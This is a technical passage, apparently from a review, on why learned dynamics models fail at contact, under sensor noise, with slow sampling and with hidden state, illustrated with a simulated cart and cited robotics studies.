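For their main experiment, Parmar and colleagues used the physics simulator MuJoCo to simulate a cube 10 cm wide that falls onto flat ground, tumbles and comes to rest. The state has 13 numbers for position, orientation and velocities, and there is no control input. They produced a separate data set for each of three contact stiffness values and trained networks on between 50 and 5,000 trajectories. The best-performing networks were recurrent, meaning that they carry information forward from earlier states, in this case the last 16.

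Stiff contact is harder to predict even for a perfect model, because a slight measurement error can change when and how the cube lands. The experiment includes the simulator as a baseline, started from the same noisy states as the networks, to separate this effect from failures of learning. The table gives the baseline's mean squared velocity error for one step and its rollout errors averaged over 50 steps.

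| Stiffness k | Deepest sinking into the ground | Baseline one-step error | Baseline rollout error, position | Baseline rollout error, orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 mm | 0.0032 | 2.9% of cube width | 2.8° |
| 300 | 26 mm | 0.011 | 3.6% of cube width | 3.3° |
| 2,500 | 12 mm | 0.084 | 4.3% of cube width | 4.0° |

The baseline's one-step error was 26 times as large for the stiffest cube as for the softest, but it accounted for only about half of the networks' training error on the stiffest cube. With plenty of data, the rest of the training error was nearly ten times as large for the stiffest cube as for the softest. Networks trained on 5,000 trajectories of the stiffest cube fitted their data worse than networks trained on 100 trajectories of either softer cube.

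Going from 50 to 5,000 training trajectories also cut the gap between training error and test error by a factor of more than 100 for the two softer cubes, but by a factor of less than 10 for the stiffest. In rollouts, the model trained on 5,000 trajectories of the stiffest cube still had larger errors than the one trained on 50 trajectories of the softest. The test trajectories came from the same process as the training trajectories, so these errors are inside the support.

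Parmar and colleagues attribute errors at impacts partly to the way models are trained. Many functions fit the same data, and common training methods tend to find the smoothest one, which is wrong at an impact. Steep dynamics also make the training error harder to minimise. The experiment covers only one simulated object at three stiffnesses. Real objects are probably even harder to model, because even the stiffest simulated cube sank 12 mm into the ground, while real impacts often deform an object too little to see.

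### Building contact into the model

*ContactNets*, an earlier paper by Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020), describes a remedy that avoids learning the jump directly. For a mass that falls onto rigid ground, the model has only one unknown, the height of the ground. The laws of motion determine when the mass reaches that height, and the rule that it stops there produces the jump.

For a tumbling cube, the model learns smooth functions that give the distance from each corner to the ground and the directions in which contact forces act. A conventional simulator then calculates the forces so that surfaces do not overlap, they push only when they touch and never pull, and friction removes as much energy from sliding as possible.

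Training such a model on its predicted motion would be difficult because a tiny change in the learned ground height can switch an impact on or off, making the prediction error jump. Instead, for each recorded transition, the training procedure searches for contact forces that explain the observed change in velocity while violating the contact rules as little as possible. The remaining mismatch and violations make up the loss, which changes smoothly with the learned distances.

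Pfrommer and colleagues tested ContactNets on 570 recorded tosses of a real acrylic cube. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network to predict the contact forces and gave it the exact motion between contacts. With 32 training tosses, ContactNets predicted rotation better than the best ordinary network did with 256, and position at least about as well. In the ordinary network's predictions, the cube sank into the table by more than 20% of its width on average, and training on more tosses hardly reduced this. In the predictions of the ContactNets version that models only the cube's corners, the average was just under 2%.

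That sinking also takes rollouts outside the training data, even though the error at impact occurs inside it. A real cube is never below the table, so no training record resembles such a state, and nothing in the data constrains the network's next prediction.

The method assumes that the motion between contacts is known exactly, that the objects are rigid and that they do not bounce. It also does not remove the largest error. If the learned ground height is wrong by 1 cm, the jump in the falling-mass example moves by 0.01 m/s in starting velocity, and within that range the prediction is wrong by the full size of the jump. The built-in structure makes this range very small with very little data.

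### Contact models since 2021

Both results are early, and later work disputes the idea that deep networks need special methods to model contact. In *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics*, Allen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) trained graph networks, which represent an object as linked points and calculate each point's motion from its neighbours, on only 8 to 16 trajectories. Without any assumptions specific to contact, these networks predicted real cube tosses more accurately than highly engineered simulators did.

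The choice of inputs may explain much of the disagreement. Parmar and colleagues gave their networks the cube's orientation and the position of its centre, and the height of each corner is a complicated function of these. *Benchmarking Rigid Body Contact Models* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested a graph network that represents the cube by its corners, with inputs that include each corner's distance to boundaries such as the floor. Contact then begins at a distance of zero however the cube is turned, so the jump remains but is much easier to locate.

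*Model Predictive Control of Tensegrity Robots via Contact-Aware Graph Neural Dynamics Model* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares two additions to a graph network that models robots made of rods held in place by cables. Adding links between touching parts improved the network's accuracy, but giving it each point's distance to contact as an input improved accuracy more.

Guo and colleagues also found limits to the success of graph networks. They simulated 12,000 tosses of 17 objects and compared a graph network with a tuned simulator and a hybrid of physics and learning, but none was best throughout. As they made the cubes bouncier, the graph network's position error stayed roughly constant while the other two methods' position errors rose, but all three rapidly got worse at predicting rotation. They tested two of the methods on other shapes and on several cubes at once. Rotation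 errors grew with the number of faces before levelling off, and both position and rotation errors grew slightly with the number of cubes.

Xu and colleagues use a conventional simulator to detect contacts and learn only the resulting motion. Their model receives the distance and direction from fixed points on the robot to nearby surfaces. For each robot, they generated 100,000 random simulated trajectories of 100 steps. Over rollouts of 500 steps, the average position error was 0.004 m for a cart with a pole, which touches nothing, and 0.057 m for a walking robot 1.2 m wide. The walking robot also has many more joints, so contact may not explain all of the difference. These figures are averages over time and over 2,048 trajectories, so they do not bound the error at the moment of impact.

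Ataei, Nabian and colleagues (2026) say in *FlashNeRD* that the fixed contact points are themselves a limitation. A planner that used their newer model got a robot onto all six test platforms, while the version with fixed contact points got it onto one. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) also reports lower trajectory errors and more stable rollouts for a model that represents contact explicitly.

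Despite this progress, *RiCo* (Ouyang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) still describes contact as non-smooth and hard to predict accurately. Its model restricts the interaction between objects to nearby surface points, and its inputs include a signed distance that shows when surfaces overlap. On a simulated benchmark, the model reduced position errors over 100 frames by 31–35% and orientation errors by about 38% compared with earlier models. However, the mean overlap depth between objects still differed from that in the true trajectories by 2.22 mm.

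### More data and unstable rollouts

So far, more data have helped, if sometimes only a little, but they can also make rollouts useless while improving one-step predictions. Zhang, Roque dos Santos and Cornelius (2024) show this in *How more data can hurt* using next-generation reservoir computing, a simple method for learning dynamics. The model computes features from the current state and one or more earlier states, then adds a weighted sum of these features to the current state to predict the next one. Training chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared one-step errors plus λ times the sum of squared weights, so a larger λ penalises large weights more.

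The test system is a simulated pendulum with an iron bob that swings above three magnets. Friction slows the bob until it settles near one of them, and the model has to predict which. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on noise-free trajectories, with the current state and the state 0.01 time units earlier as inputs. With λ = 0.01, the model predicted the wrong magnet for 23% of starting positions when trained on 10 trajectories and 18% when trained on 100. When it was trained on 1,000, every predicted trajectory went to infinity.

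The one-step errors rule out the obvious explanation, overfitting, in which a model matches the training points but swings wildly in the gaps between them. Zhang and colleagues measured these errors on a dense grid of states, most of which were not training points, and the errors kept falling as the data grew. The same collapse occurred when they replaced the exact formulas for the magnetic forces with 1,000 generic features.

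The problem comes from including the earlier state as an input. The pendulum's state has four numbers, and the model takes two successive states, so it has eight inputs. In the training data, the laws of motion determine each state from the one before it, so all the inputs lie on a four-dimensional surface in the eight-dimensional input space. Training does not control the model's output away from that surface. Successive states are nearly equal, so a large positive weight on the current velocity and a large negative weight on the earlier one almost cancel on the surface. The table gives these two weights for one component of the velocity.

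| Training trajectories | Weight on current velocity | Weight on earlier velocity | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | −1.50 | 23% |
| 100 | 13.93 | −14.16 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 109.56 | −109.98 | 100% |

A simplified calculation shows why the largest weights are fatal. If we keep only these two terms, the model trained on 1,000 trajectories predicts

v_next = v + 0.01(109.56v − 109.98v_prev) = 2.0956v − 1.0998v_prev.

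An error in the velocity follows the same rule. It grows or shrinks at each step by a factor r that solves r² = 2.0956r − 1.0998. Both solutions are complex with magnitude 1.049, so the error grows by about 5% per step and more than a hundredfold in 100 steps. For the model trained on 100 trajectories, the solutions are 0.997 and 0.142, so the error dies out. The real pendulum loses energy and settles, so the instability comes entirely from the model.

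The full model's behavior is consistent with this explanation. Zhang and colleagues tracked how far its rollouts moved from the surface containing the data. The average distance was around 10⁻⁴ for stable models and became infinite at exactly the amount of data at which predictions failed.

The weights grow because the sum of squared errors in the training objective grows in proportion to the number of trajectories, while the penalty for a given set of weights stays fixed. With more data, even a tiny improvement in one-step accuracy outweighs the penalty on much larger weights.

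A support check could easily miss this failure, because the current state may lie well within the region covered by the data even though the pair of successive states has already left the surface. Checking all eight numbers is better, but a union of balls extends slightly off the surface in every direction, so it accepts the small departures that the unstable model enlarges.

Parmar and colleagues similarly found that recurrent networks always predicted a single step more accurately than networks without a history, but produced worse rollouts for the stiffest cube. They suggest a different reason, namely that recurrent networks extrapolate from a smooth history of velocities, and that this stops working at an impact.

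For the pendulum, the most direct remedy is to increase λ in proportion to the number of trajectories. This removed the collapse when λ per trajectory was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹. At 10⁻⁶ the model was unstable for every amount of data, and at 100 the penalty hurt its accuracy. When λ is scaled this way, the one-step error levels off instead of continuing to fall, so a developer who selects models by one-step error alone would choose the unstable model.

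Zhang and colleagues also added small random noise to the training inputs while keeping the correct next states. The noise moves the inputs off the surface, so the model learns to return to it. A noise level of 8 × 10⁻⁵ was too low, 10⁻⁴ gave the best results, and accuracy dropped quickly above that. Leaving out the earlier state prevents the instability, but the model then fits the dynamics poorly unless the time step is unrealistically short. A longer delay between the two states reduces the problem by making them less alike, but it requires more training data and adds another setting to tune.

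## Noisy measurements and sampling that is too slow

The friction peak would mislead an engineer even if the sensors were perfect. Real sensors add noise and take readings only at intervals. Either problem can make a model wrong in the middle of its training data, and recording more transitions in the same way may not help.

### Noise in the recorded state

Suppose the cart's true speeds are uniform between −2 and 2 m/s and the forces do not depend on the speed. An engineer fits the rule "next speed = a·v + b·u" by least squares. The correct values are a = 0.95 and b = 0.1.

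Noise in the recorded next speed does little harm once there is enough data, unless its mean is nonzero. Noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s raises some records and lowers others regardless of the current speed, so it doesn't systematically shift the fitted line. The typical error in a is about 0.43/√N after N transitions, or 0.004 after 10,000.

Usually, though, the same speedometer supplies both speeds, so the current speed is noisy too. This noise spreads the current readings over a wider range without changing the next speeds to match, and the fitted line comes out too flat. Let η be the noise in the current reading. Least squares divides the covariance of the two readings by the variance of the current one. With independent noise, this gives

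a_fit = 0.95 · Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(η)) = 0.95 × 1.33/1.58 = 0.80.

*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) derives the same shrinking factor for any straight-line relationship. The force coefficient stays at 0.1 because the engineer knows the forces exactly and they are independent of speed. The fitted drag is therefore (1 − 0.80)/0.1 = 2 N per m/s, four times the true value of 0.5. When the cart is moving at 2 m/s with no applied force, the model predicts that it will slow to 1.6 m/s at the next step, but it slows only to 1.9 m/s.

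Collecting more data does not eliminate the error caused by measurement noise. *Sample Efficient Algorithms for Linear System Identification under Noisy Observations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why for linear systems with many variables by splitting the estimation error into two parts. One part comes from products of unrelated noise terms and shrinks like 1/√T over T samples. The other comes from multiplying the noise in each reading by itself. These squares are never negative, so their sum grows in proportion to T. The sum it is divided by grows at the same rate, so this part of the error settles at a nonzero value.

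The bias depends on how large the noise is relative to the spread of the data. With a better speedometer, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the fitted drag is only about 4% too high. With the original speedometer and true speeds confined to ±0.5 m/s, a falls to 0.24. Packing the data into a small region lowers the dispersion, which tightens the Lipschitz bound, but it also increases this bias.

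A neural network has the same problem, though its errors are distributed differently. With enough data, it learns the average next speed for each reading. Near the middle of the range, the true speed is as likely to be slightly above the reading as slightly below it, so the network's predictions are nearly correct. But the cart never goes faster than 2 m/s, so when the reading is 2 m/s, the true speed can only be lower. The true speed averages 1.6 m/s at that reading, and the network predicts a next speed of 1.52 m/s, which is further from 1.9 m/s than the straight line's prediction.

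### The wrong equation predicts readings better

The biased line is still the best linear predictor when future readings are equally noisy. A high reading is probably high partly because of noise, and the smaller coefficient corrects for this. When predicting the next true speed from noisy readings, the true equation has a root-mean-square error of 0.475 m/s, compared with 0.436 m/s for the biased line. The biased line also has a lower error on a held-out test set from the same speedometer (0.66 m/s against 0.69 m/s), so ordinary validation would select the wrong drag.

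A proof about the cart must use the true speed as the state. The controller from the failed proof was u = 4.8 − 2v, with a speed limit of 1.9 m/s. Under this controller, the biased model predicts a next speed of 0.6v + 0.48, so a cart starting from rest never exceeds 1.2 m/s in the model. The proof now succeeds with a margin of 0.7 m/s, but the real cart still breaks the limit.

The same mismatch occurs in clinical prediction models. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) ran simulations that varied how precisely predictors were measured when fitting a model and when validating it. A difference between the two could miscalibrate the predictions so badly that the model was no longer clinically useful. They give the example of blood pressure, which researchers often average over several standardised readings while a clinic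 may not. Similarly, replacing a poor speedometer with a good one could make a dynamics model's predictions worse until someone refits the model.

Noise also makes the estimated support too wide. About 10% of the cart's readings lie beyond ±2 m/s, although the cart never moved that fast. A union of balls around the readings would therefore include a true speed of 2.3 m/s.

### Speeds computed from positions

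Many machines measure position and compute speed by subtracting successive positions and dividing by the time step Δt. If the position errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the computed speed has an error of √2·σ/Δt. For σ = 1 mm, this is 0.014 m/s at ten readings per second and 1.4 m/s at a thousand. *Numerical Aspects for Approximating Governing Equations Using Data* (2018) gives the same 1/Δt scaling. Computing acceleration requires differencing twice, so its noise scales with 1/Δt².

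The usual signal-to-noise ratio does not reveal this. On a 10 m track, a 1 mm position error is negligible, however large an error it causes in the estimated speed. *What is a Relevant Signal-to-Noise Ratio for Numerical Differentiation?* (2025) finds the traditional ratio ineffective for sampled data and derives a different one.

*Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019) compared four differencing methods for estimating velocity and acceleration from a simulated trajectory. Once the noise was large enough, the errors of all four grew roughly in proportion to it, and they were larger for acceleration than for velocity. Smoothing before taking centred differences worked best at most noise levels, but it made the velocities less accurate when the data was fairly clean.

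Differencing positions also makes noise in the next state harmful. Each position reading is used to compute two successive speeds, so a reading that is too high makes the speed before it too high and the speed after it too low. Suppose the cart's speed noise of 0.5 m/s comes from differencing positions with errors of 3.5 cm. If we ignore the change of speed within a step, the fitted coefficient is 0.72, lower than the 0.80 from a speedometer with the same noise, and the fitted drag is more than five times its true value.

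### Motion between the samples

Even noise-free readings leave out what happens between them. Suppose a mast on the cart vibrates nine times a second with an amplitude of 1 cm, and a sensor records the position of its tip ten times a second. At reading number k, the position in centimetres is

cos(2π · 9k/10) = cos(2πk − 2πk/10) = cos(2π · k/10).

A vibration of one cycle per second gives exactly the same readings, an ambiguity called aliasing. A model of the slow vibration matches every sample in the training set and in any test set recorded at the same rate, but halfway between the first two samples its prediction is off by 1.9 cm. The model can safely be used in a proof about the mast's position at the sampling times, but not in a proof that the mast never touches a nearby object.

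Recording the mast's velocity as well removes the ambiguity only if the model must treat velocity as the rate of change of position. Without that constraint, a general linear model can fit both the position and velocity measurements with a slow vibration in which the position changes at minus one-ninth of the recorded velocity. *Inverse Problems for Matrix Exponential in System Identification* (2016) uses the term "system aliasing" for the general problem, in which the data can determine how each sample leads to the next and still be consistent with several continuous motions.

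Capturing the mast's vibration requires more than 18 readings a second, twice its frequency. *Systems Aliasing in Dynamic Network Reconstruction* (2016) gives a corresponding minimum rate for linear systems, and *A Sampling Theorem for Exact Identification of Continuous-time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2022) extends the idea to a class of nonlinear ones. Both minimums depend on the system, so an engineer has to know something about its fastest motion before choosing a rate. The engineer can easily check the measured frequency by making a second recording at a different rate. At 11 readings a second, the mast's 9-cycle vibration looks like 2 cycles per second, while a vibration that really was 1 cycle per second would still look like 1.

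### Models that fit only one time step

A model can also misrepresent the motion between samples even when the sampling is fast enough to determine that motion. Some learned dynamics models predict the rate at which the state changes, and a numerical integrator uses that rate to compute the next state. The simplest integrator, forward Euler, multiplies the rate by the time step and adds the result to the current state. Because such a model appears to describe continuous motion, users may run it with a different time step from the one in the data.

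Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, tested whether this is safe. They trained models on states spaced Δt apart, then ran each model with many other step sizes and compared its predictions with held-out states at the same times. A model passes their convergence test if its error at steps smaller than Δt stays close to or below its error at Δt.

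Their simplest system was a frictionless oscillator, with noise-free data at Δt = 0.1 and a linear model that could represent the true equations exactly. When the model was trained with Euler steps, its error was very low at h = 0.1 but rose sharply at even slightly larger or smaller steps. At h = 0.01, its trajectory diverged from the true one. The same linear model passed the test when trained with RK4, an integrator that evaluates the rate of change four times per step.

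In suitable units, the oscillator moves around a circle in the plane of position and velocity. An Euler step is a straight line, so a step along the tangent would end outside the circle. To reach the next data point, the learned rate has to point slightly inward, by about 5% of the radius per unit of time. With steps of 0.1, this inward pull exactly cancels the integrator's outward error. With very small steps, there is little outward error to cancel, so the pull acts as friction that the real oscillator does not have, and the oscillation loses half its amplitude in just over two cycles.

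For a linear equation with one variable, Krishnapriyan and colleagues prove that the error in the learned coefficient is at most a constant times Δt^p, where Δt is the time step and p is 1 for Euler and 4 for RK4. This error cancels out of the predictions when the evaluation uses the same time step as training, so a normal test set cannot reveal it.

The Euler models also failed on two versions of a pendulum, a predator-prey system and a simulated fluid flow, while the RK4 models passed. Krishnapriyan and colleagues report that when h is below Δt, models that fail typically have errors orders of magnitude larger than those of models that pass. A better integrator only raises the Δt at which models start to fail. On the oscillator, a second-order integrator passed at Δt = 0.01 but failed at 0.2, and even RK4 failed at 0.5.

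The same thing happened with SINDy, a method that writes the rate of change as a sum of a few terms chosen from a list. SINDy usually estimates the rates by differencing the data. The fitted models failed the convergence test with two-point differences but passed with five-point differences.

The problem arises when someone changes the control rate or needs a proof about the motion between samples. A planner that always uses the training time step is unaffected, because the Euler model is accurate there. A support score does not detect a change in the time step, which is not part of the state-input pair. The convergence test does, but Krishnapriyan and colleagues designed it for systems that are neither chaotic nor extremely stiff, and they stress that passing it does not show that the learned motion is the true one. A model of the mast's slow vibration could pass, because its predictions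 converge smoothly to a motion that agrees with every recorded point.

### Sampling faster, then smoothing

Faster sampling reduces aliasing and integration error, but it can make the effect of noise worse. At 100 readings a second, the real change in the cart's speed per step is ten times smaller than before, while the noise is just as large. The true speed coefficient is 0.995, but noise of 0.5 m/s lowers the fitted value to 0.838. The fitted drag is then (1 − 0.838)/0.01 ≈ 16, or 32 times the true value.

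The extra readings are more useful for averaging. If the engineer averages each group of ten and fits the rule over steps of 0.1 s, the fitted drag is about 0.67, which is still a third too high but far better than 2.

Kuang and Lin (2025), in *Debiasing Continuous-time Nonlinear Autoregressions*, work out this trade-off for methods that first estimate rates of change from noisy data and then fit an equation to them. They write that the bias has been "largely overlooked and under-theorized" amid renewed interest in SINDy, one such method. They smooth the data over windows that contain more readings as the sampling gets faster. The bias then vanishes as the number of readings grows and the time step shrinks toward zero. At any fixed time step, some bias remains however many readings are taken.

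They offer two ways to reduce the remainder. One subtracts an estimate of the bias. The other estimates each state twice, once from the odd-numbered readings and once from the even-numbered ones, so that the noise in the two estimates is independent. Both require a reliable value for the noise covariance. The theory also assumes smooth motion. An impact violates that assumption, and smoothing across one would blur the jump that the model needs to learn.

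Recent methods build the smoothing into a neural network. *Data Denoising and Derivative Estimation for Data-Driven Modeling of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Yao, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) fits a network that gives the state as a function of time and requires the result to behave like a trajectory of a dynamical system. It differentiates the network instead of the readings, then passes the cleaned states and rates of change to SINDy. *A Weak Penalty Neural ODE for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2025) adds a training penalty based on integrals over time, which filter out noise that differencing would amplify.

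### Correcting the estimate

Errors-in-variables methods leave the readings noisy and correct the fit. If the engineer knows the noise variance, the simplest correction subtracts it from the variance of the current readings. For the cart, the denominator goes from 1.58 back to 1.33, and a returns to 0.95. But the correction is sensitive to the assumed noise level. If the engineer believes the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s when it is actually 0.5, a becomes 1.04, which describes a cart that speeds up by itself.

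Using an instrumental variable avoids the need to know the variance. Here the instrument is the previous reading, which is related to the current true speed but has independent noise. Dividing the covariance of the next and previous readings by the covariance of the current and previous readings gives 0.95, because the noise drops out of both covariances. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with this method, the error shrinks with the amount of data at the same rate as it would without sensor noise.

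Their result covers stable linear systems in which the inputs can influence every part of the state. The state matrix must also be invertible, so that no part of the state is lost within one step, and the noise must be independent over time. Speeds computed by differencing position readings violate the noise condition because consecutive speeds share a reading, so the engineer would have to go back one reading further.

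Fitting over several steps also reduces the bias. Suppose the cart coasts without any force and the engineer chooses a so that applying the model k times best predicts the reading k steps later. Noise in the starting reading still multiplies the fitted k-step coefficient by 1.33/1.58, but this shrinkage is spread over k steps. The fitted a is 0.87 for two steps and 0.93 for ten, which lowers the estimated drag from 2 to 1.28 and 0.66, respectively. Longer horizons are less useful in systems that amplify small errors, because noise in the starting state can grow until it dominates the prediction error.

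Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, trained models on a weighted sum of the errors at several horizons. With noisy observations, these models predicted future states better than models trained on one step alone. In their two-step linear example, putting all the weight on the second step produced a large bias, whereas weighting both steps equally reduced the estimate's variance without significant bias. However, their analysis of this example assumes the starting state is known exactly, so it leaves out the noise that shrinks the cart's coefficient.

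### Bounding the noise

An engineer can keep every model that agrees with the data up to a known noise limit, instead of estimating just one. Suppose the speedometer is never wrong by more than 0.05 m/s, and it reads 2.00 m/s and then 1.90 m/s as the cart coasts. The coefficient must lie between 1.85/2.05 = 0.90 and 1.95/1.95 = 1.00. Further transitions can only narrow this range, and they never exclude the true coefficient. With a limit of 0.5 m/s, the same two readings allow any coefficient from 0.56 to 1.6.

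When the measurement of the current state is also noisy, the noise sets used earlier for reachability need to be larger. The next reading can differ from a times the current reading by as much as (1 + a) · 0.05, which depends on the unknown a. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) enlarges the noise set for linear systems, but this requires a guaranteed upper limit on the effect of the unknown dynamics.

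Inflating the uncertainty too much can make a method unusable. *Tube-Based Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Systems With Noisy Data* (2026) shrinks the sets of permitted states and inputs to leave room for the uncertainty, and must assume that neither set becomes empty. In *A System Parametrization for Direct Data-Driven Analysis and Control with Error-in-Variables*, Brändle and Allgöwer (2024) derive a condition on the signal-to-noise ratio that determines whether their method is usable.

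A wrong noise limit can invalidate the guarantee, although the error sometimes shows up in the data. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (2026) replaces the hard limit with an assumed noise covariance. In one experiment, the true noise level was 1.1 and the assumed level was 1. No model was consistent with the data under that assumption, so the method returned an empty set.

Noise also affects measurements after training. *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026) first designs a controller from noisy data, assuming that state measurements during operation are exact. That controller's stability guarantee does not extend to noisy operation. A redesigned controller accounts for the disturbances but guarantees only that the state can be kept within a region around the target.

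## Hidden state that the data do not record

A hidden state is a quantity that affects the next state but is not among the model's inputs. The weight of a load or the grip of a road, for example, may never be logged. The same recorded state-input pair can then lead to several different next states, which researchers call state aliasing. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), whose *STORI* benchmark modifies Atari games to make them less predictable, note that aliasing from missing variables persists however capable the model is.

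### Two carts in one log

Suppose the cart carries an unrecorded payload in half of the runs, raising the total mass from 1 kg to 2 kg. Doubling the mass halves the acceleration, so the next speed is 0.95v + 0.1u for the light cart and 0.975v + 0.05u for the heavy one. At 2 m/s with a braking force of −5 N, the light cart slows to 1.4 m/s and the heavy cart to 1.7 m/s.

The log contains both outcomes for the same inputs, but the model can give only one answer. The answer with the smallest total squared error is the mean, 1.55 m/s. Over the whole rectangle, the model converges to

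0.9625v + 0.075u.

This is the equation of a cart with a mass of 1.33 kg, but no cart with that mass ever ran. Bishop (1994) points out in *Mixture density networks* that the average of several correct values is not necessarily correct.

More data only make the model's estimate of the average more precise. If the payload changed at random between transitions, n records of this braking step would determine the mean to within about 0.15/√n m/s. That is 0.015 m/s for 100 records and 0.0015 m/s for 10,000, but the model's prediction would still be wrong by 0.15 m/s for either cart.

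Now suppose the cart has to stop before a wall 0.70 m ahead. It brakes at −5 N from 2 m/s, and in each step its position advances by 0.1 s times the speed at the start of the step. In the model, the successive speeds are 2, 1.55, 1.12, 0.70 and 0.30 m/s, so the cart stops after about 0.57 m. A proof that it stops before the wall therefore holds for the model. The heavy cart needs eight steps and about 0.80 m, so it hits the wall while still moving at more than 0.5 m/s. Every speed and force on the way lies in the data. (Allowing for the change of speed within each step shortens both distances by about 0.1 m, and a wall at 0.60 m then gives the same result.)

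### Why a hidden payload is not noise

Barsainyan and colleagues split the variance of the next state, given the model's inputs, into two parts. The first is the randomness that would remain if the inputs included the full state. The second is the variance of the average next state across the possible hidden states. For the braking cart, the first part is zero and the second is 0.15², or 0.0225.

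Single-step records cannot distinguish a hidden payload from random disturbances of ±0.15 m/s, because both scatter the next speed in the same way, but their effects over a whole stop are very different. If the mass were redrawn at random at every step, high and low errors would partly cancel, and the cart would hit the wall in 3 of 32 stops, or about 9%. Because the payload actually stays on board, the heavy cart's next speed is 0.13 to 0.15 m/s higher than the model predicts at every step, and the cart hits the wall in half of all stops.

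This persistence also makes the payload detectable. When the prediction errors of each run are plotted in order, they keep the same sign throughout a stop, whereas independent noise changes sign about half the time. Training procedures usually shuffle the transitions, which removes this pattern.

### Why support scores and ensembles miss it

Nearest-neighbour distance and estimated density depend only on speed and force, which are the same for both carts. A query from the heavy cart can match a training pair in the densest part of the log and still get a prediction that is off by 0.15 m/s.

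Ensemble disagreement also fails because an ensemble of deterministic networks captures only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and should vanish with unlimited data. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, distinguish this from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system or its measurements. On the cart's log, every network converges to the same average, so the disagreement vanishes while the error remains.

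Chua and colleagues train each network on transitions drawn at random from the log with replacement, which can hide even the uncertainty about the average. Suppose the log has 100 runs of 100 transitions each, and 45 of the runs happen to have a heavy payload. In every resampled data set, about 45% of the transitions will come from heavy runs, give or take half a percentage point. Resampling whole runs would vary that share by about five points, which better reflects how little one can learn about the payload from 100 runs.

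Researchers nevertheless often treat agreement within an ensemble as evidence of accuracy. *Biased Dreams* (2026) describes this as the typical interpretation, both for models that predict a compressed internal state and for ordinary ones. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts rollouts to a region of low epistemic uncertainty and assumes that the model is accurate enough there. Its networks also predict a spread of outcomes, which an unrecorded payload would widen, but the rule that selects the region leaves out this aleatoric uncertainty.

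The payload does affect the fit error. The averaged model's prediction is off by 0.15 m/s on every record of hard braking at 2 m/s, and longer training does not reduce this error. An engineer who expects noise of that size may still dismiss the error.

### Predicting a variance or several outcomes

A probabilistic network predicts a variance along with the mean. For the hard-braking step, it would learn a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s, which signals to a planner that the mean is unreliable. The predicted spread is smaller where the payload has less effect on the motion. At 2 m/s with a force of 1 N, it is zero, because the force balances the drag and neither cart accelerates.

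A single bell curve centred on 1.55 m/s still peaks at a speed that neither cart reaches. Bishop's mixture density network combines several bell curves and predicts the weight, centre and width of each, so it can put half the probability near 1.4 m/s and half near 1.7 m/s. Two peaks also suggest a hidden cause with two values. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg et al., 2017) gets two-peaked predictions by giving the network an extra random input that stands for whatever the data omit.

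These outputs describe one step correctly but do not keep the payload the same from step to step. In the rollouts of Chua and colleagues, each step draws a new outcome from the predicted distribution. Even with a perfect mixture model of the cart, this procedure would give the 9% chance of hitting the wall calculated above, while the real chance is 50%. One of their variants keeps the same ensemble member for a whole rollout but still redraws the outcome at each step. The extra random input has the same limitation. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) explains that its value for a new query is independent of anything inferred from earlier records. A model could draw the input once per rollout and hold it constant, but its training would also have to hold it constant within each recorded run.

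A predicted variance helps little when the hidden condition is rare. If only 1% of the runs carried the payload, the network would predict 1.403 m/s for the braking step with a standard deviation of 0.03 m/s. The heavy cart's actual speed is ten standard deviations from that prediction. Networks may also fail to learn the variance. Barsainyan and colleagues found that two game-playing world models, DreamerV3 and STORM, greatly underestimated it in games with added random events.

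### When the payload arrives after training

The harder case is a hidden quantity that stayed constant during data collection. Suppose every logged run used the empty cart. The model then learns 0.95v + 0.1u with no fit error, ensemble disagreement or predicted variance, and it scores perfectly on held-out data. If somebody later loads 1 kg onto the cart, the model predicts that the cart will stop after 0.45 m, but the cart needs 0.80 m.

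No calculation on the log can reveal this error, because the log would be identical if the cart could never carry a payload. More data from the empty cart would not help. As with the missed friction peak, the estimated error bound is zero. Engineers can anticipate the error if they know how the machine will be used, or detect it with a runtime check that compares measurements taken after the change with the model's predictions.

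### Using a short history

The most direct remedy is to weigh the cart and make its mass an input. If that is impossible, the recent past may contain the same information. One noise-free transition is enough to calculate the mass:

m = 0.1(u − 0.5v)/(v_next − v).

For a cart that slows from 2 to 1.7 m/s under −5 N, the calculated mass is 0.1 × (−6)/(−0.3) = 2 kg. A model given the previous speed and force as well as the current ones can therefore predict the next speed correctly for either cart.

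*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to the motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Each joint contains a motor, a spring and control software whose internal states the robot cannot measure directly. A small network predicts the joint's torque from its current velocity and position error (the gap between commanded and actual position) and from their values 0.01 s and 0.02 s earlier. Collecting the training data took less than four minutes because the robot's 12 identical actuators can record in parallel.

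On validation data, the network's error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an idealised actuator that delivers any commanded torque instantly. On data from the walking controllers trained later, the errors were 0.97 and 5.74. Controllers trained in simulation with the idealised actuator, or with a hand-built model that Hwangbo and colleagues had tuned for more than a week, could not take a single step on the real robot without falling. The experiment did not include a network without past readings as input, so it does not show how much of the gain came from them.

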